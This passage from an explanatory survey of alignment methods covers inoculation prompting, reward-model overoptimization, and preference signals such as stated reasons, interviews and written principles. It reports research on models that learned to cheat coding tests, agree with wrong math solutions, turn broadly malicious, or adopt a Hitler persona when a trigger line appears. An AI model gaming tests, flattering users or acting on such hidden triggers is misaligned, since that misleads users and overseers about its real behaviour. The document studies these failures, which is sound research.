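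Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation. If the added line raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1 to 98 percent, the loss from that choice of language falls from 4.6 to 0.02, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The explanation fits their finding that the added line has to describe the unwanted behavior. They also trained a small model to speak Spanish when its prompt included "You are Bob", and that sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Inoculation worked less well in a parallel test with "You are Alice" and capital letters.

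The method also reduces emergent misalignment. When the researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts paired with insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed almost none of the broader misalignment. Plausibly, a model given no reason for the insecure code infers a malicious character from what it knows about people, then acts like that character in other contexts. A model's prior knowledge can therefore fill in a goal the developer never intended.

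Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model entirely on programs that cheated by passing only the test shown in the prompt. They tried four instructions that asked for this cheating, and with two of them the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. It presumably learned syntax and format from the examples without learning to cheat by default.

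The wording can matter a lot. In another of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the training answers always agreed with the user's solution to a math problem, which taught the model to agree even with wrong solutions. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this effect much more than adding "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

### What inoculation leaves behind

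Inoculated behavior can return when a prompt resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code when the users in the training data requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and also saw almost no misalignment in standard tests. But when they phrased the test questions like requests for teaching materials, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect.

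In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the format of the training data. They then repeated the training with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the new models almost never called themselves Hitler by default, but they did so nearly every time the line was present. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters."

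In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned to associate bad behavior with an invented word, and an instruction that negated the word often still triggered the behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt was more likely to bring a behavior back if it put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompts produced. Similarity of internal states predicted the behavior's return better than similarity of wording, but the evidence is correlational and covers only one model family.

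These failures are another case of several goals fitting the same data. If every Spanish answer comes with a request for Spanish, the examples fit the rule of speaking Spanish when asked to, but also the rule of speaking it whenever the prompt contains the words "speak Spanish". The second rule gives the wrong result for "Never speak Spanish." A person would find the first rule far more natural, but a model's training may favor the second or a mixture of both. Adding examples with the opposite instruction would help distinguish the two.

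Training a model on answers it wrote itself seems to help in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving false answers to trivia questions. The original training line later triggered misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the examples and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had. When GPT-4.1 had written the examples, harmless and opposite versions of the line triggered no misaligned answers. The same approach didn't reliably help a different model.

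An example answer is evidence about a goal only when combined with an explanation of why its author gave it. The instruction can supply part of that explanation, and the model fills in the rest from what it already knows. Inoculation works because developers can change the explanation without changing the answer, but they can't be sure which explanation the model has learned.

### Optimizing against an imperfect reward

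Prior knowledge and labels together might produce a reward model that judges nearly all ordinary answers correctly. That model may still fail when a system searches for the highest-scoring answers, because the search also finds answers that score well by mistake. Critics of Barnett's argument similarly say that judgment about as good as an average person's may be adequate for everyday requests, but not for a system that optimizes much harder than people do.

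Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized language models against these smaller models and tracked both scores. The true reward first rose and then fell even as the smaller reward model's score kept improving, a pattern called overoptimization.

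They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers. This is the quantity that the penalty in RLHF limits. For a system that generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, K is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of K, the true reward R closely followed these formulas:

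Best of n answers: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25 in the first formula, the true reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to 0, its starting value, when d reaches 4.

For the true reward to fall like this, the reward model's errors have to be worse for unusual answers. If the model has learned to favor longer answers, for example, optimization may produce answers far longer than any in the training data, where additional length no longer helps. If the errors were instead random, independent of the true reward and as variable as it is, about half of any apparent gain would be real, so the true reward would keep rising, only more slowly.

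Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on K had much the same effect as stopping the optimization early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also estimate that collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes would raise the true reward, since the reward model would then learn about the new kinds of answers.

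Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A learner receives M comparisons of pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the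 prompt. It then picks a relevant answer, but its choices can diverge by at most K from those of a starting model that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain over the starting model is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K exists because a system that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers. The limit from M exists because the learner has no information about answers outside its comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so at best the learner finds the highest reward among those 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ × √(2 log N) above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with N.

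If σ is 1 and one answer in a hundred is relevant to a prompt, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3. Using a million comparisons raises this limit by only 37 percent, to 4.5. With 10,000 comparisons, increasing K beyond 5.3, roughly the divergence from picking the best of 545 answers, does not raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the bound also holds for noisy comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, and that with enough data and a large enough K, a learner can come within a factor of about √2 of it. The bound explains why gains level off, but not why they fall. In the proof that a learner can come this close to the bound, the learned reward is the best possible estimate given the data, so it has no systematic errors for optimization to exploit.

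They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and smaller Qwen3 models as the learners, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained reward model, they picked the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the peak true gain across all numbers of answers. They checked which function of M best described these peaks. The table shows the share of variation that each function explained for the smallest learner, with noiseless comparisons.

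| Growth with the number of comparisons M | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2 |
| log M | 99.0 |
| √M | 80.3 |
| M | 57.1 |

The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for the exact form of that growth. The top two functions are practically tied for this learner, and with noisy comparisons log M fit slightly better. The two larger learners favored √(log M). To get the same improvement again that came from going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a developer would need about 150 million comparisons if gains grow with log M, and about 1.2 billion if they grow with √(log M).

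The theory also leaves out prior knowledge. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so in the theory, comparing two answers about train tickets gives no information about a third. A pretrained model can generalize from one answer to similar ones, so the bound doesn't limit what it could achieve. The learners in the experiment were pretrained, and their gains still grew slowly. But the researchers fitted the height and steepness of each curve to the data, so the experiment tested only the curve's shape. A model with better prior knowledge might start higher or improve faster and still follow a curve of the same shape.

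In both experiments, the judge was another reward model, so its choices reflected the true reward by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that people's labels can also differ from what they actually want. This is a separate source of overoptimization, which their experiment doesn't measure. If annotators prefer an answer that confidently recommends an overdose to one that hesitantly gives the correct dose, harder optimization will produce more answers that confidently recommend overdoses.

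## Signals that carry more: reasons, descriptions and written principles

A developer learns less from each additional comparison, and may learn more by asking people for something other than another choice. The traveler who takes the train to Vienna out of fear of flying could say so in one sentence. The developer would then know, without more comparisons, that this traveler wouldn't mind if a colleague or a parcel went by air. If a preference could have any of 16 equally likely reasons, naming the right one provides 4 bits of information, while a choice between two options provides at most 1.

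### Reasons attached to comparisons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can predict all the choices from color alone. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may score the red one higher. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, but the annotator could indicate that size matters by adding "because it picks up the large box".

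Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to decide which part of the reward should explain the choice. A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and turns the description of the task into a vector θ. The reward model learns to turn each recording of the robot's behavior into a vector φ, and the reward is the product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

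φ₁ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

φ₂ = φ − φ₁

reward = φ₁·θ + φ₂·θ

Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the first term only, so the stated reason has to account for the choice. The stricter of two versions also penalizes any difference between the two behaviors in the second term. A further penalty stops the first term from making up the whole reward.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, θ is (1, 1) and the reason points in the direction (1, 0). A reward model that represents the chosen behavior as (0, 3) and the rejected one as (0, 0) predicts the choice well, with a reward gap of 3 and an ordinary loss of 0.05. But the gap in the direction of the reason is zero, so the new loss is 0.69, and the squared difference in the remainder adds a penalty of 9 before weighting. Representing the chosen behavior as (3, 0) gives the same ordinary loss, so ordinary training can't distinguish the two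 representations. But the second lowers the new loss to 0.05 and the penalty to zero, so training that includes these terms strongly favors it.

This calculation doesn't force the first number to represent size. If large boxes were always red, the reward model could use that number for redness instead. Hwang and colleagues trained on several tasks at once, which helps. The larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when it had to push it, but the reason was the same in both tasks, so size is the simplest feature that fits.

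They then swapped the colors and checked how often the reward models still gave the preferred behavior a higher reward. The table shows the results for models that worked from camera images.

| Training data and method | Pick up (%) | Push (%) | Place (%) | Pull (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from one task | 16.7 | 61.0 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| Choices from four tasks | 53.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 58.7 |
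| Choices and reasons, without the split | 80.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| Choices and reasons, strict ReCouPLe | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Scores of 16.7 and 5.3 percent are far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which shows that those models had learned to follow color. When the models received numerical data about the scene instead of images, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. In the pulling task, strict ReCouPLe scored 86.0 percent, slightly below the 90.7 percent from training on choices from all four tasks.

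Reasons also helped somewhat on a task that the reward models had never seen. After training on 2,000 comparisons with reasons from each of three other tasks, strict ReCouPLe judged 66.3 percent of comparisons on the new task correctly, compared with 54.7 percent for a model trained on choices alone.

Collecting a reason for every comparison would be expensive, so Hwang and colleagues tried including reasons for only a quarter of them. With numerical data and swapped colors, accuracy in the picking task was 78.3 percent, compared with 82.0 percent when every comparison had a reason and 54.0 percent for single-task training on choices alone. Increasing the comparisons per task from 1,000 to 2,000, all with reasons, raised accuracy to 91.3 percent, while the other methods soon stopped improving. A reason can therefore make later comparisons more useful, because the reward model has already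 learned which feature matters.

A program, rather than people, generated all of these choices and reasons. In the cube tasks, it always gave the true reason. In the three-task experiment, it named each feature with a probability proportional to the exponential of that feature's contribution to the better score. If a firm grip contributed 2 points and avoiding a wall contributed nothing, the program named the grip 88 percent of the time.

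People's stated reasons are less reliable. Most participants in Wu's experiment explained why they had chosen an answer that they had in fact rejected, so some reasons are probably made up afterward. Strict ReCouPLe would do badly with such reasons because it attributes the whole preference to whatever the annotator wrote. It would also discard real reasons that the annotator left out. For example, if an annotator prefers an answer because it is both accurate and kind but writes only "more accurate", the reward model would learn to treat kindness as irrelevant. Annotators also can't mention problems they didn't notice, such as an overdose.

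### Reasons that a model supplies

A language model can also guess the reason. In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A language model compares this demonstration with behavior the person did not choose and writes down the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters new objects, the language model decides which ones play the same role under that intent. It treats modeling clay like the paintbrush but treats a dish scrubber as irrelevant, even though the scrubber looks more like a brush. The robot then applies the reward it already learned, without further training.

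In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, the method did better than matching objects by appearance or name similarity. It also worked on a real robot arm.

However, the model guesses the reason from its prior knowledge, so the guess adds no evidence from the person. Packing a paintbrush fits "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" equally well, but only the first includes the clay. If the guess is wrong, the robot will apply the wrong intent to every new object. The person can read and correct a written guess in a few seconds, which provides real evidence of what they want.

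### Targeted questions

A learner that can detect where its evidence is weak can target its questions there. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee. In the demonstrations, the person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but gives little attention to how close it comes to people. An earlier method by some of the same researchers detects such neglected features from patterns in the demonstrations. The usual next step is to ask for more demonstrations, which requires more work from someone who has already struggled to attend to everything at once.

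Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for comparisons instead. The robot represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop, and forms initial beliefs about the weights from the demonstrations. It keeps these beliefs for features that the person handled carefully, but treats all weights as equally plausible for features that the person neglected. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight near zero. It then asks the person to compare the two movements expected to reveal the most about the weights, which will usually differ in a neglected feature.

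Discarding bad evidence matters because a learner may need to see many choices to overcome it. Suppose the careless demonstrations leave the robot 99 percent sure that the person doesn't mind hot coffee passing close by. In fact the person does mind and picks the more distant path 88 percent of the time, while someone who didn't mind would pick it 50 percent of the time. Each choice of the distant path multiplies the odds that the person minds by about 1.76. The robot needs nine such choices in a row to conclude that the person probably minds, whereas it would need only one if it started from even odds.

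The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. Under Xing's model, this should increase the person's attention to the difference that matters, without suggesting which option is better.

In simulations, the corrected beliefs improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped the robot recover the person's reward significantly more accurately, and they worked better together than alone.

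These gains depend on a list of candidate features. If the list omits the noise the robot makes, the robot will never ask about it. If the language model wrongly dismisses a feature as irrelevant, the robot will rarely ask about that feature. The method also assumes that people focus on the feature they are asked about. If someone is asked to focus on distance but picks a path because it keeps the mug upright, the robot will take the choice as evidence about distance.

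### Interviews about lasting preferences

A clarifying question, such as which file to use, concerns one task, but an interview can establish preferences that hold across many, so the person doesn't have to explain them each time. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model interviews the person in ordinary language and infers their preferences from the replies. The method, Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE), is meant for people who have only a vague sense of what they want or haven't thought about difficult borderline cases. The interviewer can bring up cases they would never have mentioned.

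A free-form interview may waste time, though, on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) therefore uses a language model to select the relevant features and a statistical method to choose the most informative questions. Such statistical methods had mostly been limited to simple tasks with a fixed set of features.

Neither approach can ensure that people have a settled preference. People asked whether the climate matters to them when they travel may say yes because the question suggests a respectable answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people contradict themselves even about a greeting, which an interviewer who asks each question only once would not notice.

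### Descriptions in people's own words

People can also describe what they want without being asked. A developer can put such a description into a model's prompt, or give it to a reward model along with each answer so that the same answer gets different scores for different people. This avoids part of the loss that comes from fitting one reward to everyone. In the college admissions chatbot example, a student who writes that money is tight should hear about the Pell Grant even if most customers would rather not read about it.

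A description can express wishes that ratings of single items cannot. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) gives the example of a student who wants to take courses A and B together because they complement each other. The student also needs at least one of D and E, but doesn't want both because they overlap. Choosing five courses out of ten gives 252 possible schedules. If we treat the wishes as firm rules, so that the student takes both A and B or neither, and exactly one of D and E, 60 schedules remain. Scores for individual courses could not separate these 60 from the other 192, because a course's score is the same whatever else the student takes.

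People can also describe wishes that their behavior contradicts. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) points out that someone may want to see long, thoughtful history videos even if they have rarely watched any. A system that learns mainly from clicks and likes would not recommend them.

Most of the evidence on how well descriptions work comes from recommender systems, which choose products, films or posts for people. The standard method is collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the choices of people with similar histories, so it has little data to use for new users. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, found that predictions from written profiles were substantially better for new users and remained competitive as histories grew. Combining profiles with histories worked best, so each evidently contains information that the other lacks. A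 language model could also convert the profiles into a small table of features that kept most of their predictive value, which makes it easier to check what a system has concluded about someone.

People also know things about their tastes that a long record of behavior doesn't reveal. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared people's guesses about how they would rate films with the forecasts of recommender systems, some trained on more than 30 million ratings. The people's guesses were more accurate. But the test measured how well people predicted their own approval, and a person may approve of a film or flattering advice that does them no good.

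Other results are more modest. In Google Research's *REGEN*, a system's top ten suggestions included the desired office product 14.0 percent of the time when users' written criticisms were added, up from 12.4 percent without them. In *Rushes* (2026), GPT-5 was given a user's history and correctly predicted which of four options the user would pick 34.2 percent of the time. Always picking the most popular option was right 36.4 percent of the time, and collaborative filtering 37.7 percent. This shows that a language model's prior knowledge of people in general is a poor substitute for data about what these particular users choose. It doesn't count against descriptions, since GPT-5 got records of behavior and not the users' own account of their tastes.

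Products and films are also simpler than an assistant's answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) studies chatbots directly. Its baseline is a platform that always uses the model with the highest average value to users. Sending each prompt to the model that suits the average user best beat this baseline 54 percent of the time, and also taking the individual user's tastes into account raised that to 65 percent. Telling a single model what the user likes beat the baseline 68 percent of the time, about as often as choosing among ten models, though this comparison depends on how much users value links in answers. A statistical model of users' preferences determined the winners, so the percentages are only as accurate as that model.

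These studies all measure how well a system predicts or satisfies people's tastes. They don't test whether a description tells an agent what it must not do. It may not, because people leave the same things out of descriptions that they leave out of instructions.

### Strength of preference in free text

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, but descriptions often give some indication, with phrases such as "I slightly prefer" or "I can't stand". Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked people to describe their tastes in roles they might be given. A language model converted each description into cardinal utilities, which the researchers used to assign the roles. When many people wanted the same roles, participants preferred these assignments to those produced by simpler methods.

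However, the language model has to choose the numbers, and different choices can lead to different decisions. Suppose a student strongly prefers a morning laboratory session, but the afternoon session has a better teacher, which is worth 5 points. "Strongly prefers" could mean 8 points, which makes the morning session better, or 3, which makes the afternoon session better. Asking people what they would pay, as Whitfill and Slocum did, at least gets the number from the person who has the preference.

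### Written principles

Developers can also write down general principles and train a model to follow them. A principle can cover cases that are missing from the comparisons. For example, "Never open payroll files without permission" applies even when opening them would bring a larger benefit than in any case the annotators compared.

In Anthropic's early method, a model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers in light of a principle and learns from the rewritten versions. In the next phase, a model compares answers by the same principles. Anthropic's current constitution gives reasons for many of its principles. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by their source. A company that builds a product on one of OpenAI's models can normally override its users' instructions but not OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI has also trained models to reason about the relevant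 safety rules before they answer, an approach it calls deliberative alignment.

A written document makes some of the developer's choices public. Anyone can read that one consideration takes priority over another and object to it, which they couldn't do by reading the parameters of a reward model. The document shows how the developer has decided questions on which the people it affects disagree, though it doesn't resolve their disagreements.

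Training can still lose some of what a principle expresses. Suppose a model acting as the annotator prefers the answer that respects a ban in 999 out of 1,000 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is log 999, or about 6.9. The ban has become a penalty of 6.9 points, so a violation could still score higher if it brought a larger benefit than any in the data. To keep the ban strict, a developer would have to enforce it separately, for example by denying the agent access to the folder.

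### Why a principle still needs interpretation

A written principle is an instruction, and it has the same kinds of gaps. "Respect people's privacy" doesn't determine whether an assistant arranging a meeting may look at a colleague's calendar. The developer could add that information is private unless its owner has shared it with the user, but someone would then have to decide whether a calendar open to the whole company counts as shared. Every clarification introduces words that also need interpreting, so at some point the model has to rely on its own understanding of what the authors meant.

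Principles can also conflict. Suppose a user is about to send a weak first novel to publishers and asks an assistant for its opinion. Honesty and kindness call for different answers, or at least different emphasis. A set of 20 principles has 190 pairs, and each pair might conflict in many ways, so the people who write them can't settle every case in advance.

A strict order of priority doesn't solve this, because it has the same fault as an infinite penalty. If honesty always comes first, the smallest gain in honesty outweighs any amount of kindness, and the assistant should list every clumsy sentence in the novel. If honesty only counts for more than kindness, the model has to judge how much more, and the document would need to convey that, which is hard to do in words. Either way, the model first has to recognize that both principles apply, and it will miss the conflict if it doesn't see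 a tactful omission as a matter of honesty.

Different models may interpret the same document differently. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma learned different values from the same comparisons, and a text leaves at least as much room for a model's prior knowledge to influence the result. A model may also react to the wording of a rule instead of its meaning. Some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained adopted an unexpected character even when instructed never to do so.

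Developers therefore have to test which interpretation a model has learned, and most ordinary tests won't reveal it. Suppose one agent has learned never to open payroll files, and another has learned never to open files with "payroll" in their names. Both would pass a thousand tests in which the payroll files had "payroll" in their names. A test with salaries in a file called "Q3 figures" would tell them apart, but only a developer who had thought of the second interpretation would include it. Asking the agents to state the rule might not help, because both could recite it correctly.

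Errors of interpretation are more systematic when a model applies the principles. Human annotators would probably misread a principle in different ways, but a single model will make the same mistake every time, so its labels will look very consistent.

### Costs and failures compared

The richer signals differ in when people do the work. Giving reasons adds work to individual comparisons, descriptions and interviews take time from each user, and principles take a lot of effort at the start but little effort for each case after that.

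| Signal | What it conveys | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a choice | Which feature decided a comparison | An extra sentence for some or all comparisons | The stated reason may not be the real one |
| Targeted question | A preference about a feature that earlier data left open | A few comparisons per person | Nobody asks about features missing from the list |
| Interview | Preferences that apply to many tasks, including borderline cases | Each person's time and patience | Questions can create the preferences they ask about |
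| Free-text description | Tastes, combinations and exceptions in the person's own words | A short text from each person | People omit what they take for granted, and a model guesses the strengths |
| Written principle | Rules for cases that nobody has compared, including bans | Careful drafting and testing | The model may learn a different interpretation from the one intended |

Developers can combine several of these signals, but the signals are less independent than they look if one language model interprets them all. A model that takes "private" to mean "secret" may misread a user's description, fail to ask about calendars in an interview and apply a privacy principle too narrowly. The three results would agree and seem to confirm the mistake. A better check would be to have people choose between actions in cases where the two meanings lead to different ones, because the model doesn't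 have to interpret the word to record their choices.
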